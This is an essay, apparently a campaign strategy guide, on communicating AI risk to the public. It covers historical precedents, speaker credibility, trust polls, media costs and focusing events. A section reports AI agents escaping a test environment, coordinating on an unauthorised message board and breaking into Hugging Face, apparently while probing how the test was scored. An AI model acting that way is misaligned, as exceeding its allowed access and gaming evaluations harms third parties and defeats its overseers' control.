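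Around 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining. Ida Tarbell drew national attention to the company's methods with nineteen articles in *McClure's Magazine*, published from November 1902 to October 1904 and then collected as a two-volume book. *McClure's* cost ten cents and sold several hundred thousand copies a month, mostly to middle-class readers with no connection to the oil business.

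Tarbell explained monopoly through the price of shipping a barrel of oil. In 1872, Rockefeller and other refiners made a secret deal with the railways. The public rate for carrying a barrel of crude to Cleveland would have been 80 cents, with 40 cents refunded to members of the scheme. Independent refiners would have paid the full 80 cents, and the railway would have given 40 cents of that to the members, so the independents would have been paying their competitors for every barrel they bought.

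Oil producers found out and protested, and the scheme collapsed before the rates took effect. But while the threat lasted, Rockefeller bought more than 20 of Cleveland's 26 refineries. Readers who knew nothing about freight could see why an owner would sell.

Tarbell relied heavily on court testimony and official inquiry reports, much of which had been public for years. She also interviewed Henry Rogers, a senior Standard executive, over about two years. Her best-known documents came from a boy at a Standard plant whose job included burning old records. He noticed the name of his former Sunday school teacher, an independent refiner, on some of the papers. They showed that railway clerks were telling Standard about its rivals' shipments. Rogers stopped seeing Tarbell after she published the papers.

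She had a personal stake because her father, an independent oil man, had suffered from the 1872 scheme. But she gave a whole chapter to what Standard did well. She objected less to the company's size than to its methods, and wrote in her autobiography that "they had never played fair."

Several laws followed, though Tarbell can't take equal credit for all of them. Congress strengthened the ban on secret railway rebates in February 1903, only a few months into her series, and the railways themselves wanted that law. In 1906 the Hepburn Act gave federal regulators power over railway rates and interstate oil pipelines. After Kansas oil producers protested, Congress requested a federal investigation, which confirmed that Standard still benefited from secret rates. The Justice Department sued in November 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts.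 Congress passed the Clayton Act and created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914.

In *The Prize* (1991), a history of oil, Daniel Yergin calls Tarbell's book arguably the most influential book on business ever published in the United States. In *Titan* (1998), a biography of Rockefeller, Ron Chernow admires her reporting but finds errors and signs of a family grudge. Historians generally credit her with making Standard's conduct understandable and giving politicians a reason to act on it.

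Prosecutors could use a law from 1890, and they had to prove their case with their own evidence. Ohio's supreme court had already ordered the local Standard company out of Rockefeller's trust in 1892. New oil fields in Texas and elsewhere also helped competitors grow, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to roughly 65% by 1911. Henry Demarest Lloyd had made many of the same accusations in an 1894 book without comparable results, so Tarbell also benefited from good timing and a president, Theodore Roosevelt, who was willing to sue large companies.

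A campaign that followed her example would need to find AI's equivalent of the 40 cents, which might be a contract that gives a cloud company's own AI division chips at a price its rivals can't get. Her example also gives little hope of quick results. The break-up came more than eight years after her first article, and Rockefeller, who still owned shares in the successor companies, became richer.

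### Rewriting an abstract paragraph

A campaign leaflet might begin like this:

AI threatens to concentrate power in a few unaccountable firms and states. As they control more of the most advanced AI, they will erode checks and balances, with profound effects on democracy. We need to act urgently to ensure that AI's benefits are distributed fairly.

Hardly any of this is false, but a reader can't picture it or tell what the campaign wants. A concrete version could cover only the risk that AI replaces officials who might refuse an order:

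In 1972, a White House lawyer gave the head of the US tax agency a list of people who supported President Nixon's opponent and wanted them investigated. The tax chief locked the list in a safe and did nothing. Presidents have always needed other people's help to abuse their power, and some of those people have refused. Today's AI can't replace all of them. If future AI can, and it obeys only the president, nobody will be left to refuse. Congress should require government AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders and keep records that courts can inspect.

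| Abstract version | Concrete version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "a few unaccountable actors" | A president | Readers know what a president can do. A leaflet about companies would need a different example. |
| "checks and balances" | A tax chief who locks a list in a safe | The reader sees a check working before hearing how it could disappear. |
| "frontier capabilities" | AI that can replace officials | The danger comes from what the AI does, and most readers don't know the technical term. |
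| "they will erode" | "If future AI can, and it obeys only the president" | Full replacement is a forecast, and it is dangerous only under a condition. |
| "profound implications for democracy" | Tax investigations of political opponents | A specific abuse lets readers judge for themselves how serious it is. |
| "a fair distribution of AI's benefits" | A duty to refuse unlawful orders and keep records | Sharing the benefits wouldn't restore the missing check. |

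The new paragraph is longer and leaves out chips, secret loyalties and the slow loss of public influence. Each of those needs a separate explanation, because someone who reads about four mechanisms in one leaflet will probably remember none of them.

The story also leaves out that the tax chief, Johnnie Walters, consulted the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who agreed that Walters should do nothing. Including Shultz would make the account fuller without changing its point. Keeping the word "some" matters more, because officials have often obeyed improper orders, and a leaflet that claimed they always resist would be easy to refute. The campaign could test a version without Nixon's name for Republican readers, who may see a story about a Republican president as an attack on their party.

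## Choosing who speaks and through which channel

The campaign for the 72-hour rule has a script and must now decide who will read it. The speaker could be an AI executive, one of his engineers, a professor, a priest, a mother or the local mayor. Viewers would probably believe some of these people more than others.

What psychologists call source credibility depends mainly on expertise (whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject) and trustworthiness (whether they think the speaker is honest). Shared identity also helps, largely because people trust members of their own group more. Audiences see AI executives as experts but trust them little. They may trust a mother at a school meeting more, even if they think she knows little about AI.

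Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some readers and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across four topics, the trusted sources won over a net 23% of readers and the distrusted ones 7%. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the claim but no longer connected it with its source. A well-chosen speaker may therefore matter most just before a vote.

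People also find speakers more convincing when they argue against their own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) found that a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger prosecutors, but not when he argued for weaker ones. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) found that a correction about climate science was most effective when attributed to Republican politicians, presumably because people didn't expect it from them.

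Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee public trust. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that about 88% of surveyed scientists considered genetically modified food safe, while the share of Americans who agreed fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. The essay argues that whether people accept a technology depends partly on how much they trust the institutions that develop and regulate it.

### Whom people say they trust

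AI executives do badly in polls. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, and 45% had none. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a survey of 1,566 registered voters by the consultancy Veleonis, found negative net ratings for all eight executives it covered, from −3 for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to −66 for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

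Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warns about AI more than most executives, scored −33 in that survey, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scored −51. But in the survey of young adults mentioned earlier, more people distrusted Amodei (about 75%) than Altman (about 70%), according to *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. Together, the two surveys don't show that candour about danger earns trust. Amodei's milder rating among voters may only mean that fewer of them had heard of him.

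Surveys suggest that the public trusts independent researchers more than AI companies. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked US adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, their answers included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. The institute is a campaigning nonprofit, so it had an interest in the answer. When Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and 21% included AI companies, though people might trust experts to regulate AI without finding them persuasive.

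The word "independent" seems to matter here. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes an Annenberg study in which Americans viewed AI scientists with more suspicion than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worried about unintended consequences. They may have been picturing the people who build AI. If so, the caption "professor at the state university" should work better than "AI scientist". It may not work equally well with everyone, because University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party, even though opinion on AI isn't polarised.

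CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) covers a survey in which people trusted AI chatbots more than faith leaders, corporations or civil servants. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher than chatbots, which suggests that AI campaigns should consider doctors. The surprisingly low ranking for clergy is an average over people who mostly have no connection to any particular priest, so it doesn't show how a congregation would respond to its own.

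These polls don't cover parents or local officials. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, could describe that harm to the US Senate in 2025 from personal experience, as no engineer could. But being a parent doesn't give someone authority on whether AI agents can evade monitoring. Americans generally trust local government more than Congress, and a county official whose computers went down in a cyberattack could describe the attack convincingly. Whether either kind of speaker would raise support for the 72-hour rule is a guess.

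Trust ratings can't settle who should speak, because a trusted speaker may have nothing convincing to say about AI. No published experiment seems to have given the public the same AI warning from different speakers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which AI experts were randomly assigned a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner or a *WIRED* journalist. But each author's passage was different, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the words.

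The campaign could run a cleaner test without deceiving anyone. An executive, a former engineer, a professor and a parent would all sign one short statement, and each group of participants would see it with a different signatory's name. Five groups of 1,570 people, including a control group, would cost about $19,600 at the recruitment price used earlier.

### Executives who say their product is dangerous

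An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone also tells investors that he is building something extraordinarily powerful. His warning may also lead to rules that his company can afford and its rivals can't. In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Many Americans would find this plausible, since most respondents to a May poll by CBS News (2026) thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves.

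There are good reasons to doubt that warnings about AI are just marketing. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Geoffrey Hinton, who has no model to sell, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades denying that their products did harm, which they probably wouldn't have done if frightening people were good marketing.

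These replies show that the warnings aren't simply a sales trick, but an executive can sincerely fear superintelligence and still prefer the version of a law that suits his company. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, the year after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. So Altman's motives matter more for judging the rules he proposes than for judging whether the danger is real.

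An executive who asks for a slowdown seems to be arguing against his own interest, which should make him more convincing, but suspicious listeners can work out that slowing every company together would keep the leaders ahead. Executives' warnings also failed with conservatives in dial groups. A campaign might do better to quote an executive's admission ("even the man selling it says he might lose control of it") and have someone else explain what should happen next.

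### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing development.

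Employees ought to be good messengers, since they know the systems and many of them would lose money in a slowdown. But some of their bosses also signed this letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their signatures made it harder for the companies to dismiss the letter, but sceptics could more easily call it an industry position.

The request in the frontier lab employees' open letter was deliberately narrow. A supporter who blogs as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the request covers preparing to slow down, not slowing down now, and leaves the worst dangers vague. People who disagree about whether to slow down now and what the worst dangers are could therefore sign it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

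Some news coverage lost the distinction between asking for the tools to slow AI development and asking for a slowdown. *Fortune*'s *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories wanted tools for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. thezvi expected opponents to blur the two demands, but here a reporter with no obvious stake did so. A campaign whose demand depends on the word "tools" should expect reporters to leave it out.

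The letter reached journalists and companies. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary for Bloomberg, reports that Meta declined to comment and Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Altman said in a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but the letter probably didn't change his mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach had rattled him, and that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

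There seems to be no poll on how many Americans heard of the letter, and nobody can separate its effect on public attention to AI from the effect of the news about escaped agents. Its clearest legacy is the phrase "pacing the frontier", which 80,000 Hours now advises people to bring up with their representatives because the idea no longer sounds fringe.

The 76 personal comments beneath the letter may be more useful to a campaign than the 1,171 signatures, because a viewer can picture a person more easily than a list of names. In one comment, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI can do says the recent pace still came as a shock to him.

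### Pope Leo and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) about AI, on 25 May 2026. Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* reports that he called for regulation to curb "the distorting effects of technological power", for people to make all decisions about weapons, and for help for workers whose jobs are at risk. OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) quotes him calling for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

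Much of this concerns concentration of power. The pope is a less natural messenger for warnings about loss of control, since he stresses that AI systems merely imitate intelligence and don't understand what they produce. He presented the text alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who later signed the employees' letter. People who distrust AI companies might wonder why Olah was there.

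The encyclical runs to about 42,300 words, so few people will have read it, but jokes about it spread widely. AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) describes a video about the pope's call to "disarm" AI, posted by an Instagram account with more than three million followers with a caption that included "I'm not even Catholic". It also quotes a 27-year-old comedian who said people had been looking for a response to AI and that the pope was the first world leader in her sphere to give one on this scale. These anecdotes show enthusiasm, perhaps mostly among people who already disliked AI, but no published survey seems to measure whether the encyclical changed anyone's mind.

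Technology leaders and policymakers also supported the encyclical three months later, as McLellan (2026) describes in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*. An official of the World Council of Churches, which represents mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches, called it "incredibly important", according to Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups*.

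Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment is a discouraging precedent. Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans before and after it and found no general shift in beliefs about climate change. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it tended to give the pope less credibility on the subject. More hopefully, Schuldt and colleagues (2017) found in an experiment that a brief reminder of the pope made people more likely to see climate change as a moral issue.

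Leo may have an easier task, because opinion on AI follows party lines much less than opinion on climate change did in 2015. He is also popular, with a net rating of +34 in an NBC News poll that Blaze Media cites, compared with −20 for AI. The campaign could ask a bishop in a committee member's district to mention the 72-hour rule, which would at least connect the pope's general appeal to a specific bill.

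### What a minute of attention costs

After choosing a speaker, the campaign has to decide where people will hear her. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, tried to compare YouTube channels about AI risk by the attention they get for their money. They estimate:

viewer-minutes = views × length of video × share watched

Abramovitch and Chen assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video when creators didn't supply their own data. This gave roughly 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. They guessed that his work had cost $1 million in total, including his time, or about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, which buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advert buys about the same.

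Suppose the campaign has $30,000 and can match Miles's rate with a ten-minute video. It would get about 950,000 viewer-minutes, or roughly 287,000 views at 3.3 minutes each. Spending the same money on promoting an advert would get about 250,000 viewer-minutes but a million views. The video would therefore get nearly four times as much viewing time from about two-sevenths as many views. The advert's figures are a little too favourable because its price leaves out production.

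The choice could reverse if the campaign needs to reach a particular committee member's constituents. If a third of the video's viewers live in the United States and are spread evenly over its 435 congressional districts, only about 220 live in that member's district. The campaign can show the advert to that district alone, although narrow targeting may cost more.

All these rates are uncertain. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, objected that Abramovitch and Chen had credited his TikTok clips with 18 viewer-minutes per dollar when the correct figure was 160. The two sides also disagreed about whether to count his unpaid weeks as a cost. Trazzi added that viewers watch only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, so the 33% assumption would make a podcast's viewer-minutes nearly three times too high. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had received about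 $4.4 million in grants, a quarter more than first estimated.

Abramovitch and Chen then multiply the minutes by scores for the audience's importance, how well the message comes across, and how closely it matches the donor's values. They say good channels produce 150–300 of these adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. These figures aren't comparable with the raw 8 for adverts, and the scores are largely opinion. Trazzi thought his YouTube channel deserved a combined score of 2.7 instead of the 0.2 he had received, which would make it look more than thirteen times as effective with the same audience.

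The table lists these estimates alongside channels whose costs nobody seems to have estimated for AI. The conversation row assumes a canvasser who is paid $20 an hour and has three ten-minute conversations per hour.

| Channel | Reach | Depth | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Potentially millions | Usually a minute or two | No media cost, but staff time |
| Long online video | Thousands to millions | Several minutes | About 32 for Miles, on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate |
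| Short video | Often very large | Seconds to a few minutes | 18 or 160 for the same clips |
| Documentary film | Small in cinemas, larger online | An hour or more | No estimate for AI |
| Paid advert | As large as the budget | About 15 seconds | About 8, without production |
| Conversation | One person at a time | Ten minutes, with replies | About 1.5, on the assumption above |

News coverage can start a wider conversation. King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over the week, the stories led to additional social media posts on the subject equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. But editors decide what a story says.

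A documentary can influence people who make the effort to see it, though perhaps not for long. After Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in 2006, purchases of carbon offsets rose by about 50% in areas near cinemas that showed it, according to Jacobsen (2011). He found little sign that the effect lasted a year.

Conversation has some of the best evidence of lasting change, although it looks hopeless in the table. Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to talk with voters in Miami for about ten minutes about transgender people. Three months later, those voters were still less prejudiced than voters who had talked about recycling. Persuading someone to call Congress about AI may be harder or easier than reducing prejudice. Friends can also have such conversations for free, which is why 80,000 Hours lists talking to friends first among its suggestions.

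### Why views don't measure persuasion

The Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied lasted about an hour and had some 180 listeners, or about 11,000 viewer-minutes. Buying that many on YouTube would cost $1,300. Measured in viewer-minutes, the talk is equal to 44,000 people each watching 15 seconds of a promoted video, though hardly anyone would expect the two audiences to end up with the same understanding.

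Views are an even worse measure, since a platform can count someone who was scrolling past. One of Trazzi's clips had 1.4 million views on TikTok. About 217,000 people watched it to the end, and 11,000 followed the account, or 0.8% of the views. Following is a better sign of interest than watching, but those 11,000 may already have been worried about AI. Recommendation systems are designed to show a video to people who will like it, so a popular video about AI risk probably reaches many who already agree with it.

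Channels can also buy views. Trazzi says that some AI podcasts pay for promotion and that a very low ratio of likes to views reveals this, for example 50 likes on 20,000 views. Abramovitch and Chen reply that paying for distribution is reasonable as long as the money spent is counted as a cost. That is fair for measuring attention, but a donor who sees only the view count could mistake bought views for public demand.

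*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a response to an earlier post, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A campaign can instead track the calls each video brings by giving each one its own link to the page for calling a representative. If a ten-minute video brings 300 calls and an advert brings 90, the campaign has learned something it couldn't get from view counts. Some of those people would have called anyway, and only a randomized comparison can account for them.

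### Who pays the speaker

Online creators can seem like friends with no stake in the AI debate, which makes them attractive to anyone with money to spend on it. Several channels on the safety side run on grants, and Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* openly advertised three paid months for twenty people to make videos about AI safety. Mox promised donors about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. But someone who comes across a fellow's clip on TikTok won't learn about the funding from a page that donors read.

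On the industry's side, *WIRED* reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a pro-industry super PAC, was paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. 80,000 Hours makes a more serious accusation, that somebody is funding bot farms to exaggerate support for the AI race. It admits it doesn't know who, and its evidence is mostly what its author sees on X, so a campaign shouldn't repeat this as fact. 80,000 Hours also takes a side in the debate and funds its own video channel, AI in Context.

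US consumer rules require influencers to disclose when a company pays them to endorse a product, but election rules generally don't require them to disclose that a political group paid for a post. As a result, viewers often can't tell whether a political post was paid for.

Disclosing who paid for a message can weaken its effect. Eisend and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of sponsored content and found that labelling it helped people recognise it as advertising and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. In politics, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found that attack adverts from unknown groups were more persuasive than the same attacks from a candidate, but that this advantage disappeared once viewers learned who the groups' donors were.

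So hiding the payment can work as long as nobody finds out. Those studies didn't measure what happens when a journalist reveals it months later. That would presumably reduce trust more than an early disclosure, since viewers would learn about the payment and the secrecy together. A safety campaign has particular reason to avoid this if it demands that AI companies report what they would rather hide.

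The campaign for the 72-hour rule could pay a creator for her time and let her express her own opinions. She could say near the start, "A group that wants this law paid for this video, and I wrote it myself." If she would be embarrassed to say that to her audience, the campaign should choose another speaker.

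## Communicating after an incident

So far the campaign for the 72-hour rule has chosen its own timing. But when AI agents break into a company's computers, reporters start calling, and legislators who had ignored the subject want something to say about it. Political scientists call such an incident a focusing event, a sudden, widely reported event that draws attention to a policy problem.

Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents for *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as one that, among other things, is fairly rare, does harm or hints at greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The last condition helps campaigners because officials and lobbyists usually learn of a problem before the public does and can settle it among themselves.

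In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills, but in August 1990 it unanimously passed the Oil Pollution Act. Most of the ideas in the act were years old. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why that mattered. Problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and a law becomes likely when somebody brings all three together. Kingdon calls this opportunity a policy window. It can close within weeks, so a group that starts drafting its bill after the accident will probably be too late.

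A focusing event may still not produce enough votes to pass a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Polls put support for wider background checks on gun buyers at around 90%. Four months later, a proposal to widen the checks got 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60.

### Why attention fades, and why some risks never get it

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972) describes how public interest usually rises and falls after a dramatic event. The event alarms people, but they are confident that society can fix the problem. Then they learn what the fix would cost and who would have to give something up. Their interest declines, and another issue takes over. Downs expected this cycle when most people don't suffer from the problem in daily life and the story stops being exciting. Both conditions fit loss of control of AI well.

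He also noticed that agencies and programmes set up at the peak of attention tend to outlast it. That is a reason to ask for something permanent, such as an office that receives incident reports, in the first weeks after an incident.

Public concern about AI can last after attention fades. In Pew Research Center's *AI and its impact topline* (2025), concern rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, which was nearly all of the increase since 2021. It was still 50% in June 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the 14-point rise was probably due more to a product anyone could try than to any accident.

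Two accidents that do similar harm can get very different reactions. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson et al., 1988) attributes this to how news of them spreads. Scientists, reporters, agencies, campaigners and neighbours each pass on only part of what they hear, so a risk can seem larger or smaller by the time the public learns of it. The public's reaction then does further damage. In 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and about 250 had measurable contamination, but more than 100,000 queued to be screened, and buyers elsewhere shunned the region's produce.

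Slovic explains such reactions by saying that people treat a small accident in an unfamiliar technology as a sign of what is coming. They learn nothing new about trains from a crash that kills dozens. An AI incident that hurts nobody could therefore still alarm people, provided somebody explains what it might be a sign of.

### After Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Within about a month, WIN-Gallup International had polled more than 34,000 people in 47 countries. Support for nuclear power fell from 57% to 49% across those countries, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. The pollsters got the "before" figures by asking people to recall their earlier opinion, which some will have remembered wrongly. Graham and Coppock suggest a similar two-step format for events everyone has heard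 of.

Polls that repeated the same question show that the Fukushima accident affected support for nuclear power for much longer in some countries than in others. In Britain, Ipsos MORI found support for new reactors at 47% in November 2010, 36% in June 2011 and 50% that December. In the United States, Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear energy just before the accident and 57% a year later. In Japan, opponents of restarting reactors outnumbered supporters in the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper's polls for more than a decade, until February 2023, when 51% were in favour after energy prices had risen sharply.

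Germany had the strongest policy reaction to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, although it was 9,000 kilometres away. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors the previous autumn. Three days after the earthquake she suspended that decision, and in June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, an earlier phase-out law to return to, and a state election two weeks after the accident in which the Greens threatened Merkel's party. Britain had no comparable movement and kept its plans to build reactors. A campaign about AI in a country where few people have organised should expect something closer to the British result, and plan for public attention to last months.

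### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI companion chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether its chatbot had caused his death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

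Both lawsuits gave reporters a named child, parents willing to speak, and transcripts to quote. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued. Within three weeks, Garcia and Adam's father had testified to a Senate subcommittee. Several states later passed laws on chatbots and children.

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, whereas searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit. They attribute the difference to examples that come to mind easily, which make a harm seem common, and to people's interest in news they can relate to their own lives. Any parent, for example, can imagine losing a child. People in the researchers' focus groups kept bringing up Setzer and Raine as examples of the worst that AI could do.

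The search data support a weaker conclusion than that. Garcia's lawsuit also got national coverage, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for another ten months, so a sad story about a child is evidently not enough to raise them. Raine's case differed in that ChatGPT had many more users than Character.AI, and by August 2025 reporters could present his death as part of a pattern. In the same two weeks, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots flirt with children, and investors announced a super PAC to fight AI regulation. Those stories probably prompted some of the searches. Search services also tend to report interest relative to a peak, so "near zero" can still mean many thousands of searches.

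A campaign that wants to use a person's suicide in its messaging should ask the family first. It should also follow the guidelines for reporting suicide, which advise against describing the method or blaming a single cause. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of media reports on celebrities' suicides and found that suicides rose by about 13% afterwards.

### The Hugging Face breach

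Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

Shah (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, overseen by its safety and security committee. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to hand over complete records so that independent researchers could find out what had happened. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own findings the same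 day.

Public accounts of the breach changed considerably over time. In late July, Shah referred to "one of its AI models" and Delangue to a "rogue agent". METR later counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, about 700 of which joined the attack. In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reported that researchers had traced warning signs to two months before the breach. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have acted faster on some early signs of unauthorised behaviour.

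Other details make the breach less frightening. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported a week after the disclosure that the AI had reached four accounts and researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Analysts blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate the test properly. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The breach is good evidence that agents can do serious things nobody asked for, in large numbers, before anyone notices, though people could still stop them.

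### Conservatives who didn't believe Elon Musk

The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk when the news broke. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

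The script began with problems that people already recognised, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to catastrophe and ended with six proposals. One would make AI companies report worrying incidents, and another would require a "kill switch" for emergencies.

In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the appeal to the three executives with a plain account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had never heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals in this round found future catastrophes plausible, whereas earlier participants had seen the warnings as scaremongering.

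That is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain loss of control, but the design doesn't rule out several other explanations. Dial groups are small, and Engagious publishes neither their size nor their scores. There was no control group. The script also changed in other ways between rounds. The second version admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, after which participants began mentioning *2001* and *The Terminator*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. Either change could have made people more receptive, as could the letter about pacing development that more than a thousand employees of AI companies published on the first day of testing.

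The second round also ended six days before the investigators published their reports, so participants heard an early version of the story. Nobody has tested whether the full version, which includes 700 agents and a badly isolated test, is more or less convincing than the early one.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The account of the breach may therefore have changed what people feared without adding any supporters for the proposals. Such an account could still help if people who find catastrophe plausible care more about the issue, but the groups didn't measure that.

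Their comments are useful for wording a demand. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific rules. Some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. The campaign for the 72-hour rule should therefore name the agency that would enforce it and the size of the fine.

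### The poll that hardly moved

One important national poll didn't shift after July, although it should have if hearing about the breach makes catastrophe plausible. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters in early October 2026 said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, "roughly the same share" as in August 2025.

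In the older poll, 58% of respondents thought AI could put humanity's future at risk, Quartz reported in 2025, and 20% disagreed, according to Government Technology. A campaign could easily compare that 58% with the 62% and mistakenly announce a rise of four points. But the 58% covers all adults and the 62% only registered voters, whereas Reuters compared voters with voters. The belief also predates both polls. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), though the wording was different.

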